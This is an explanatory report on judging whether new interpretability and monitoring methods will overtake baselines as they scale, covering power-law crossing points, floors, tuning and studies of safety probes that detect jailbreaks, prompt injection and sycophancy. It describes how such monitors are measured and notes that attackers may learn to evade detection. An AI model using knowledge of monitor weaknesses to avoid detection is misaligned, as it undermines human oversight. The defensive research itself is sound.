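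Other researchers have tried to get sparse circuits without sparse training. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix from an existing dense model as the product of two sparse ones. Each unit between the two matrices connects to only a few inputs and outputs. This approach matched the accuracy of methods that train a replacement for part of the model, while using less than 1% of their data, and its circuits usually needed fewer connections. In a model with 27 billion weights, the researchers replaced only one matrix. They replaced every matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers only in the much smaller GPT-2.

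It is also possible to limit the number of active neurons and leave the weights dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models on children's stories and kept only the most active neurons in each layer. Using a language model's description of a neuron, a reader model could tell which passages activated it 87% of the time, against 61% for a dense model with equally good predictions. The researchers fitted this formula to 35 models:

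prediction error = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the error slightly, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. The researchers see this as a route to larger interpretable models. However, the 2.3 figure is for making an already sparse model sparser. The dense model that matched their main sparse model had layers only an eighth as wide.

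### When to discount a loss caused by hardware

A laboratory that needs a monitor this month has to pay for all the chip time a method uses, even if the method is slow because the chips were designed for something else. The hardware lottery therefore doesn't justify using a slow method now. It can justify developing the method further, but only if somebody can estimate how it would perform on hardware that suited it.

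The simplest way to estimate how much hardware and software slow a new method is to count operations instead of hours. Suppose a new method matches a baseline's accuracy but takes 50 hours instead of five. If it performs a fifth as many multiplications, better software or chips might make it faster than the baseline. If it performs ten times as many, the extra multiplications explain the difference. This count leaves out the time spent moving data, so it gives an upper limit on the gains from better hardware, which engineers may never approach.

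Without such an estimate, supporters of any slow method can say that it was unlucky. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017 that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because it depends on steps other than matrix multiplication. That slowness explains why few people worked on capsule networks, but it doesn't show that they would have beaten convolutional networks if more people had.

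The estimate is possible for weight-sparse models, and it is mostly discouraging. Gao and colleagues think it will be infeasible to train the most capable models this way. Leo Gao, who wants a full understanding of how models work, calls the training cost "terrible" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and says the team accepts having to train special models because the circuits are so clean. The team argues for more research on the grounds that researchers could learn from sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 what to look for in dense ones. The bracket experiment, which doesn't depend on new chips, is some evidence for this.

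A method that fits the hardware already in use has a large advantage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes adding a module of concepts to two kinds of language model. Over a thousandfold range of computation, the module had only a small, fixed effect on the rate at which predictions improved, and the developers then trained a version with eight billion weights.

Activation oracles and debate may benefit even more, because they use language models. They can run on the same chips and software as commercial chatbots and start from settings that AI companies have spent years refining, so their supporters can't easily blame the hardware when these methods lose. Supporters of SAEs have little more reason to, since an SAE computes its features with an ordinary dense matrix multiplication.

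## Comparing scaling trends instead of current scores

When hardware can't explain why a new method loses to a baseline, supporters can still argue that the new method's error falls faster as resources grow. Researchers can check this by measuring both methods' errors at several scales, then estimating how fast each falls and at what scale they would be equal.

### Slopes and crossing points

The error of many machine learning methods roughly follows a power law:

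error = a × C^(−α)

C is the amount of some resource, as a multiple of the amount used today. Since C is 1 today, a is the current error. The exponent α is called the slope because a power law is a straight line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic, and α determines how steeply that line falls. Each doubling of the resource multiplies the error by 2^(−α), so with a slope of 0.15, each doubling removes about 10% of the remaining error.

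The new method catches up at the amount C* where the two errors are equal:

a_new × C*^(−α_new) = a_base × C*^(−α_base)

Collecting the powers of C* on one side gives C*^(α_new − α_base) = a_new/a_base, and therefore

C* = (a_new/a_base)^(1/(α_new − α_base))

For a method that is worse today, this crossing point lies in the future only if the method's slope is steeper than the baseline's. If the slopes are equal, the lines never meet. This formula gives the crossing at 31,000 labelled requests in the opening case.

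Suppose a baseline's error is 0.20 × C^(−0.05) and a new method's is 0.40 × C^(−0.15), where C is resources as a multiple of today's. The new method has twice the error today, and the exponents differ by 0.10, so the errors are equal when C is 2^(1/0.10) = 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Both errors are then about 0.14.

If the new method's slope is really 0.12, the difference is hard to notice at first. After a tenfold increase in resources, its error is 0.30 instead of 0.28. But the crossing point moves to 2^(1/0.07), or about 20,000 times present resources. With a slope of 0.08, it would move to about 11 billion times. The exponent is one divided by the difference between the slopes, so when the slopes are close, a small mistake in either one changes the answer enormously.

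The mistake looks less serious when measured in years, if resources grow exponentially. At fourfold growth a year, a factor of 1,024 takes five years and a factor of 20,000 takes about seven. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the waits would be a little over four years and about six. However, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by only 49% a year, so a laboratory with a fixed budget would have to wait about 17 years or 25. The supply of hand-labelled examples may not grow exponentially at all.

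### When the new method has a floor

A method's error may also level off above zero, for example because some of the labels are wrong or because the method discards information it needs. The formula then gains a floor, F:

error = F + b × C^(−α)

Suppose the new method's error is really 0.15 + 0.25 × C^(−0.24). It starts at 0.40, as before, and at first falls as fast as the power law with a slope of 0.15.

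| Resources, in multiples of today's | Baseline | New method, no floor | New method, floor of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.294 |
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.200 | 0.233 |
| 1,024 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.197 |
| 10,000 | 0.126 | 0.100 | 0.177 |

With a floor of 0.15 on its error, the new method never catches up with the baseline. Its error stays above 0.21 until resources reach about 315 times today's level, while the baseline's is never more than 0.20. From then on, the baseline's error is below the floor. Yet after a tenfold increase in resources, the floor changes the new method's error by only 0.011, which a small test could easily miss.

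A floor in the baseline's error can also help the case for the new method. If the baseline has the same error and slope today but levels off at 0.15, and the new method has no floor, the two cross at about 360 times present resources instead of 1,024. Explaining why the baseline must level off is therefore a better argument for the new method than only pointing to a steep slope.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the estimated slope matters more the further the forecast goes beyond the measurements. Estimating the floor as well adds uncertainty, because a lower floor with a gentler slope can fit the same points. To address this, the paper recommends leaving the largest runs out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts them.

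### Constant advantages and steeper slopes

Some improvements save the same share of resources at every scale. They lower a method's trend line without changing its slope, so they don't help it catch up any faster as scale increases. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for both kinds of improvement in the training of language models. They compared the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time.

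The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly low standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so its slope was steeper. The researchers then removed four later improvements from a modern transformer, including its newer way of encoding word order. This made the model less efficient but hardly changed its slope. Most of the individual changes they tested saved less than half of the computation.

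The models were small, with at most 29 million parameters (weights), and the researchers warn that more thorough tuning might reduce the LSTM's disadvantage. Predicting text is also a different task from detecting harmful intent. Still, if safety methods behave similarly, most refinements to a new method will improve its score but not its slope, and supporters who predict that it will overtake the baseline need direct evidence that its slope is steeper than the baseline's.

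Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an algorithm could be worse at small scales and better at large ones. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. It compares CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, with MaMMUT, which also learns to write the captions. CLIP was better when training used little computation, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The crossing stayed in that range for three training datasets and for both classifying and retrieving images. When the models were given extra training to outline the objects in a picture, the crossing for that task came at about 10¹⁸ operations.

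The researchers predicted from their smaller runs that a large MaMMUT would classify 82.0% of test images correctly and that a CLIP trained on as many examples would classify 79.6% correctly. The actual figures were 80.3% and 79.2%, so MaMMUT did win, but by 1.1 percentage points instead of the predicted 2.4. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that the large MaMMUT did worse than predicted because its training repeated the same images many times. Scaling curves for different training datasets also often cross, but *DataDecide* (2025) found that extrapolating the curves was no more efficient for choosing between datasets than ranking small models of a single size.

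### Scaling laws for safety probes

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured such trends for probes, a baseline that safety researchers use. Existing public datasets were mostly unsuitable. On the 14 where they could test how well the words alone predicted the label, a classifier that only counted words always had an AUROC of at least 0.70. On half of the 14, one of their probes reached 0.90 with just 32 labels, which left little room to measure further improvement.

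They therefore built six datasets from pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. In one pair, the first question is which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the second is which printer makes passable stage money. Each dataset has up to a million labelled examples for training and 36,000 for testing.

The last-token probe, the simpler of the two probes, is an ordinary linear probe on one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. The all-layer probe uses every layer, scores every token, smooths the scores and takes the highest. For a Qwen2.5 model with about seven billion parameters, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

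Wu and Wei trained both on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten label counts, from 32 to a million, and repeated each experiment three times. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

With a million labels, the error followed a power law in the size of the model under observation:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, and A is the predicted error for a model with one billion. For the all-layer probe on the truth task (recognising false statements), the seven Qwen2.5 models gave A = 0.147 and α = 0.216. Each doubling of model size cut the error by about 14%. The error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest.

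E(N) is also the floor that a probe approaches as it gets more labels. A second law describes the approach, with D as the number of labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N)

With no labels, the fraction at the end equals 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As the number of labels grows, the fraction approaches 0 and the error approaches the floor. The error is halfway from 0.5 to the floor when D = B/√N, so probes on larger models need fewer labels to reach that point. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, B is about 3,400.

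For a model with exactly seven billion parameters, the floor is 0.147 × 7^(−0.216), or about 0.097. With 1,000 labels, D√N is about 2,646, so the fraction is 3,400/6,046, or 0.56. The predicted error is 0.097 + 0.403 × 0.56, or about 0.32. With 100,000 labels, the fraction is 0.013 and the predicted error is about 0.10. Collecting 900,000 more labels would reduce the error by less than 0.01, while doubling the model's size would reduce it by about 0.014.

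The formula is less precise than this arithmetic suggests. It predicts that a probe on the seven-billion-parameter model needs about 8,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, but the probe needed about 16,000. Across all seven Qwen2.5 models on this task, its predictions were typically off by 0.03 and at most by 0.115.

The same equations described the other tasks, with different constants. The table gives them for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5.

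| Task | What the probe must recognise | A | α | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | A false statement | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 |
| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a user's false claim | 0.115 | 0.411 | 1,326 |
| Policy violation | Content that breaks the rule shown with it | 0.129 | 0.162 | 2,388 |
| General harm | A harmful request | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request inside a jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 |
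| Prompt injection | A harmful instruction hidden in data, such as an email | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 |

The constants also varied between model families. On the truth task, doubling model size cut the all-layer probe's error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but only 7% in Ministral-3. A laboratory can therefore reuse the form of the laws but has to measure the constants for its own models and tasks.

### Where the two probes cross

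The last-token probe needs far fewer labels to approach its floor. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it covered half the distance from guessing to its floor with about 100 labels, whereas the all-layer probe needed about 2,100. Its later progress was slower, and Wu and Wei added a constant, g, to its label law to allow for this:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B^g/(B^g + (D√N)^g)

For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, g was 0.61 and B was 304. Setting g to 1 gives the formula for the all-layer probe.

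Here the last-token probe is the natural baseline, and the all-layer probe serves as the new method. With 32 labels, the all-layer probe lost at every model size, by as much as 0.28 in AUROC on the largest model. It first outperformed the baseline at 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models, and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. A laboratory that compared the probes only at 1,000 labels would have rejected the all-layer probe, even though it does better with 100,000.

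Wu and Wei also predicted a crossing point for a model before using its data. They fitted both laws to the five Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters and predicted that the probes would cross at 9,300 labels on the 32-billion-parameter model. The measured curves crossed at 9,100. The probe they had predicted to be better was better at every number of labels.

The extrapolation predicted that the all-layer probe would lead by 0.012 on this model with a million labels, but its measured lead was below 0.005. As with MaMMUT, the extrapolation ranked the methods correctly but overstated the new method's lead.

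### How well the laws predicted larger models

The near-perfect crossing prediction was for one model and one task. In a broader test, Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the smallest three or more models in a family and predicted the next larger model's error at the largest number of labels. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the errors of the two largest models in the fit was within 0.02 in 54% of cases. When the laws predicted the error at every number of labels, they were within 0.02 in only 47% of cases.

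They also used the laws to choose a probe for 200 random combinations of model, task and number of labels. In 82% of cases, they chose the better probe or one within 0.005 of it. Always choosing the all-layer probe would have met that standard in 61% of cases, and switching to it at 10,000 labels would have met it in 68%. When the laws led to the worse probe, the extra error averaged 0.006. The laws were usefully better than a rule of thumb, but a laboratory that used the rule would not have done badly.

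The laws were more helpful for deciding whether to collect more labels or move to a larger model. Wu and Wei measured the resources each option required as parameters multiplied by labels, and considered 45 cases in which one option required at least twice as much as the other. The laws identified the option that required less in 33 of them, while a simple rule, moving to the larger model once extra labels stop helping much, identified it in 26.

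Most of these results come from base models, which have not had the training that turns them into chatbots. When Wu and Wei applied the last-token probe's scaling laws to the chatbot versions of the Qwen2.5 models, the laws overestimated the error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. The test examples also resembled the training data, except in the truth and sycophancy tasks, where the test used kinds of fact missing from the training set. The laws therefore provide little evidence about which probe would perform better on a jailbreak unlike any in the training data.

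### How many measurements a slope needs

Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes, so Wu and Wei could check how the estimated slope depends on which models are included. On the truth task, slopes estimated from two neighbouring sizes ranged from −0.08, which would mean probes get worse on larger models, to 0.57. With three sizes the range was 0.10 to 0.28, and with four it was 0.17 to 0.25. Using all seven sizes gave a slope of 0.216. The estimate became fairly stable once the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest.

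Poor tuning can distort a slope even when there are many points. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small language models with different settings, such as the learning rate, and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each size. They could not see a law with 4 or 16 settings per size, but it was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Larger models were easier to tune. At four million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

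Comparing trends could make a badly tuned new method look promising. Bad settings raise the error most at small scales, so the fitted line starts too high and falls too steeply. Suppose careful tuning would reduce the new method's error in the invented example from 0.40 to 0.34 today, but leave it at 0.28 with ten times the resources. The slope would fall from 0.15 to about 0.08, and the predicted crossing would move from 1,024 times present resources to roughly 50 million times, making the method much less likely to overtake the baseline.

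Linear probes have few settings to tune, so the problem is probably milder for them than for language models. It matters more for methods that train a large network, such as activation oracles.

### Naming the resource on the axis

"It improves with scale" could refer to several resources, and the ranking of methods may depend on which resource grows. The all-layer probe improves relative to the last-token probe as labels are added. But the last-token probe usually improves faster as the observed model grows. Its slope was steeper in 22 of the 30 combinations of task and model family that Wu and Wei tested.

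On the truth task with a million labels, the all-layer probe's lead shrank from 0.08 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to less than 0.005 on the largest. That probe's slope was 0.216, against 0.279 for the last-token probe. Based on these slopes and the smallest model's errors, the crossing formula suggests that the last-token probe would catch up at about 170 billion parameters. Raising the all-layer probe's slope by its standard error of 0.02 would move that estimate to about 2.5 trillion, and lowering it by the same amount would move it to about 40 billion. The crossing point is therefore very uncertain, although the direction of the trend is reasonably clear.

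The size law also shows how fast probes could improve as models get larger. If the Qwen2.5 trend on the truth task continued, a tenfold increase in model size would cut the all-layer probe's error by about 39%. Wu and Wei found no sign that this trend levels off within the sizes they tested. When they fitted formulas that included a minimum error to the six tasks, that minimum was never above 0.002. Supporters of a new method should therefore compare it with the probe's expected error on future models.

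SAEs also show the need to specify what is being scaled. Larger SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that with the same number of active features, larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same accuracy, and that accuracy improves more slowly as those SAEs grow. A forecast for SAEs therefore has to account for the size of both the SAE and the language model, along with the computing power needed to train the SAE.

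For activation oracles, the relevant resource may be the number and variety of training questions, and for debate it may be the ability of the judge or the debaters. Fast improvement as a resource grows is useful only if somebody can supply more of that resource. It helps the new method overtake the baseline only if the baseline can't use the resource equally well.

### Progress hidden by a score near 1

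The choice of vertical axis can also mislead. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a method that keeps removing the same share of its remaining error gains less AUROC each time. Under the Qwen2.5 size law for the truth task, doubling the model from one to two billion parameters raises the all-layer probe's AUROC by 0.020, from 0.853 to 0.873. Doubling it from 36 to 72 billion adds only 0.009, although both doublings remove 14% of the remaining error. The curve seems to level off on an ordinary graph, but the points lie close to a straight line when error is plotted against model size on logarithmic axes.

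A high AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that probes have nearly reached their limit, since they may still be improving at a constant rate. A new method that starts from a lower score has more room to improve, but that is not evidence that it will.

Logarithmic axes can also exaggerate small differences. A rise in AUROC from 0.998 to 0.999 halves the error, but on a test with a few thousand prompts, that rise may depend on only a handful of them. The linear probe already scored 0.999 out of distribution on Google DeepMind's test of harmful intent, so a slope measured there would mostly reflect those few prompts. Wu and Wei could measure slopes because they made their tasks hard enough that the probes kept making mistakes.

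## How often small-scale rankings and extrapolations hold

Wu and Wei's forecasts usually identified the better of two probes, but the probes were closely related. Developers of image and language models have tested such forecasts much more widely, because full-size training runs are expensive and they want to choose between designs using small ones. Their results give some idea of how often a small-scale ranking holds at full scale, and what went wrong when it didn't.

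### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

In 2020 the best image classifiers were convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tried a transformer instead. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them the way a language model processes tokens. A convolutional network's design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears, but a vision transformer has to learn this mostly from examples.

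After training on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, the vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, and larger vision transformers did worse than smaller ones. When trained on 9 million images from a Google collection of 303 million, a vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used a similar amount of computation, but with 90 million or more it did better. On the full collection, vision transformers needed a quarter to a half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy.

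Convolutional networks caught up with vision transformers after many researchers had concluded that vision transformers scale better. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a convolutional network that could compete with vision transformers, built from design choices that others had already studied separately. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues took a convolutional design from about the time of the first vision transformers, adjusted only simple settings, and trained it on about four billion images. It reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 TPU core hours. They estimated that a vision transformer with 90.2% accuracy would need 120,000 core hours on the same chips, and one with 90.45% would need 280,000.

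This comparison is imperfect because the vision transformers had trained on a slightly different dataset and the convolutional design suited the chips particularly well. But the researchers point out that many earlier studies had used weak convolutional baselines, and that the strongest vision transformers had received far more computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues were right to pursue a method that lost on ImageNet, but the broader forecast that convolutional networks would fall behind held only until researchers trained a good convolutional network with the same resources.

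### Retesting proposed improvements

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten model architectures and found that the best one can differ from scale to scale. This shows that rankings can reverse, but not how often a reported improvement holds up in a new test.

Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer under the same conditions and found that many brought no improvement. One explanation they considered is that a change's benefit may depend on details of the code in which its inventors first tried it.

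Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes to a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to see how much its score varied by chance. Six changes raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by more than twice that variation. After a correction for the number of changes tested, only two gains, of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points, were still significant. One of those two changes then made training fail in all three attempts at three billion parameters.

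Nine changes completed training at the larger size, and each still helped or hurt as it had in the small runs. However, the seven helpful changes' order had a rank correlation of −0.27 with their earlier order, which is no better than chance for seven items. The small runs were therefore useful for separating good changes from bad ones, but not for identifying the best. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every change, so some changes may have failed only because they needed different settings.

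### How often DataDecide's small models chose correctly

*DataDecide*, a study led by the Allen Institute for AI, provides the most direct count of how often rankings hold. The researchers trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten question-answering benchmarks. Rankings at 150 million parameters matched those at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training a 150-million-parameter model took about 2% of the computation needed for a 1-billion-parameter one.

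None of the eight ways of extrapolating with scaling laws led to better decisions than this simple ranking did with the same amount of computation. This is surprising because extrapolation, unlike a single ranking, can predict a crossing, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise.

The success rate also depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of science questions, small models predicted the better collection using 100,000 times less computation than the full-size runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they did little better than guessing. Rankings were more predictable when repeated runs agreed closely or when the collections produced very different scores. Scoring small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of by whether they chose it, made several benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the computation.

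Getting 80% of pairs right doesn't guarantee a good final choice. A ranking that put the worst of the 25 collections first and all the others in the right order would get only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, so it would be 92% correct. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, proves a similar limit for correlations. With K candidates, a correlation of r between predicted and real scores guarantees something about the loss from choosing wrongly only if

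1 − r² < 2.92/K

For 25 candidates, r must exceed about 0.94 to rule out even the worst possible choices. Typical losses are smaller than in this worst case, but a team that chooses methods from small tests should still check how much it loses from wrong choices, as well as how often it makes them.

Some failures come from how researchers run the small tests. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports more than 20,000 training runs. When small models used the usual learning rates, their dataset rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with those of larger models. When the small models used much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92.

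In recommendation systems, small-scale rankings held in one study and reversed in another. *Predictable Scaling* (2026), from Meta, reports that scaled-down models correctly ranked the candidate changes engineers would act on, with 79–88% less computation, a fairly modest reduction of about five- to eightfold. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026), giving a model information about genres made its recommendations worse at a small training scale and better at full scale. Relying on a single small test would have meant rejecting a useful change, so the paper recommends running several and extrapolating from them.

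### Optimisers and the size of their advantage

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. AdamW is the established optimiser for language models, and developers of newer ones have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives and tuned each one. In a training recipe that many earlier studies had copied, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the newer optimisers.

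No alternative optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon, fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Scaling laws fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that poor settings on the larger models explained the decline. They worked out rules for adjusting the settings as models grow. With these rules, Muon and two related optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers kept the settings fixed, the advantage quickly disappeared.

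Small tuning mistakes matter so much because the loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls very slowly as computation grows. If loss is proportional to computation to the power −0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to roughly a 40% difference in computation (0.02/0.05). Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. A similar search for Muon would have helped settle the disagreement.

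The later paper *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on language models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. These results don't directly test the forecast for seven billion parameters, because the models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and had much more training text per active parameter. Wen and colleagues had found that Muon's advantage grows with the amount of text. Still, the advantage clearly doesn't always disappear in larger models.

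Whether a small-scale ranking holds also depends on what researchers measure. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon was ahead of AdamW after the same number of training steps at every size from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But Muon's steps took longer, so AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) examines fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on new material. AdamW overtakes Muon once the original training dataset is large enough, and this happens earlier in larger models. One reason is that models trained with Muon forget more of what they had learned.

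### From loss to performance on tasks

Most successful scaling laws predict loss, but users care about how well a model does a task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

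Even the same task could produce different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, improved smoothly in one study but went up and down in another that used different models and fewer answer choices. The 39% figure is a good reason to check each task separately, but it is not a general success rate, because the three researchers drew on only two earlier projects. They also think better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable.

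A common solution is to forecast the loss and then convert it into accuracy. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the conversion fitted well, but small errors in the predicted loss produced large errors in the predicted accuracy. A serious failure can also barely show up in the loss. One change that Zhao and colleagues tested raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average benchmark accuracy by 16 percentage points.

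### Too few points and hidden floors

A forecast can also fail when the metric and the baseline stay the same. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times to repeat a limited training text. A line through the best counts for only two models, with about 34 and 49 million parameters, predicted 24 repetitions for a model with 81 million. The best count was eight, although the new model was less than twice as large as the bigger of the first two.

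Forecasts can also go wrong by leaving out a floor on the loss. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) describes using the smaller models in Pythia, a family of public language models, to predict the loss of the larger ones. A formula without a floor predicted far too low a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor cut the average prediction error for the larger models from 22% to 6% in one version of Pythia and from 22% to 10% in another.

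But estimating a floor from small models is difficult. In a 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of runs and got curves that agreed near the measurements but had very different floors. They also compared two transformer designs, one that rescales activations before each processing step and one that rescales them after. Rescaling before the step, now the usual choice, worked better at the sizes they tested. When they extrapolated to larger sizes, it stayed ahead if they assumed that both designs had the same floor, but eventually fell behind if each design could have its own. The predicted winner at very large scales therefore depended on an assumption that they couldn't test with the small runs.

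Long extrapolations can still work. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a scaling law for models of particle-physics data, fitted to 136 combinations of model size and computing budget, with several learning rates tried for each. The law predicted the losses of five larger models to within 0.7%, although the largest used 113 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The fit used many well-tuned measurements of the same quantity it was used to predict. The study also forecast the loss of one design, which is easier than predicting when two similar curves will cross.

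### How far these results apply to safety methods

None of these studies tested an SAE, an activation oracle or debate. DataDecide's 80% is the success rate for pairs of reasonable text collections on one set of benchmarks, so it doesn't mean that a safety method that loses today has a 20% chance of winning later. A single famous reversal, such as that of vision transformers, is even weaker evidence about that chance because of survivorship bias.

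Many safety properties lack a measure of progress as clear as loss is for model training. The test data in these studies also stayed the same as the models grew, but a monitor's task can change as the model it watches becomes more capable or as attackers learn to avoid detection. A trend may therefore break for reasons unrelated to the method.

The causes of failure apply more widely than the success rates. An unnoticed floor or a badly tuned baseline will make a forecast unreliable whether it is about a detector or an optimiser.

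### Tests for a claimed trend

In the opening case, supporters of the new detector might extrapolate from the results with 1,000 and 10,000 labelled requests and claim that it will overtake the simple classifier at about 31,000. The laboratory can test this claim before funding much more research.

The laboratory should first compare the range of its measurements with how far the forecast extends beyond them. The measurements cover a tenfold range and the forecast goes about three times further, which is reasonable. A claim that the lines would cross at 10 million requests would extrapolate a thousandfold from the same tenfold range. Two points still can't reveal a floor, but the laboratory can easily add more by training both detectors on 2,000 and 5,000 of the requests it already has.

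The supporters should also give a range for the crossing point. The new detector made 12 errors per 100 requests after training on 10,000. If the laboratory tested it on 1,000 other requests, chance alone could easily make that figure wrong by two in either direction. The crossing would come at about 14,000 labelled requests if the true figure were 10, and at about 104,000 if it were 14. The other three measurements are also uncertain, so the full range is wider.

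The most convincing check is a larger run that was not used in the fit. Before collecting 100,000 labelled requests and training both methods on them, the laboratory could write down its predictions of about 6 errors per 100 for the new detector and 8 for the classifier. If the new detector levels off at 10 errors per 100, this run will probably show it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* also recommends repeating runs from different random starting points to show how much of a difference is due to chance.

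Both methods need careful tuning at every scale, since the best settings at one size may be poor at another. Much of this tuning can be done with little compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate that, when language models get training text in proportion to their size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. The laboratory should also choose in advance a measure that resembles real use, such as the share of attacks missed at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

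Finally, the forecast should allow for improvements to the baseline. Suppose better training cuts the simple classifier's error by the same proportion at every scale, which with 10,000 labelled requests means a drop from 9 to 7 per 100. The new detector would then need about 83,000 labelled requests to catch up instead of 31,000, even though its own trend is unchanged.

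## Methods trained to read activations

Supporters of some new interpretability methods argue that these methods will beat established baselines as they are scaled up. With an SAE, people or language models must work out what each feature means after training. In the newer methods, a language model learns to interpret activations during training, and its developers expect it to improve with more data and computation.

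### Steinhardt's argument

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025), Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research organisation, proposed training an AI assistant to interpret networks. He was responding to a dispute between researchers such as Nanda, who test interpretability on practical safety tasks, and researchers such as Leo Gao, who want a full account of how networks work. Steinhardt thought that the practical researchers paid too little attention to how networks combine simple parts, and that a full account might be impossible to reach.

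The developers first need a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internals. For example, the assistant could predict the effects of altering the activations, or find which neurons to switch off to stop a certain behaviour. The developers then train it on very many examples. They must also make what it learns available to people, either by passing it through a narrow channel that people can inspect or by rewarding useful explanations.

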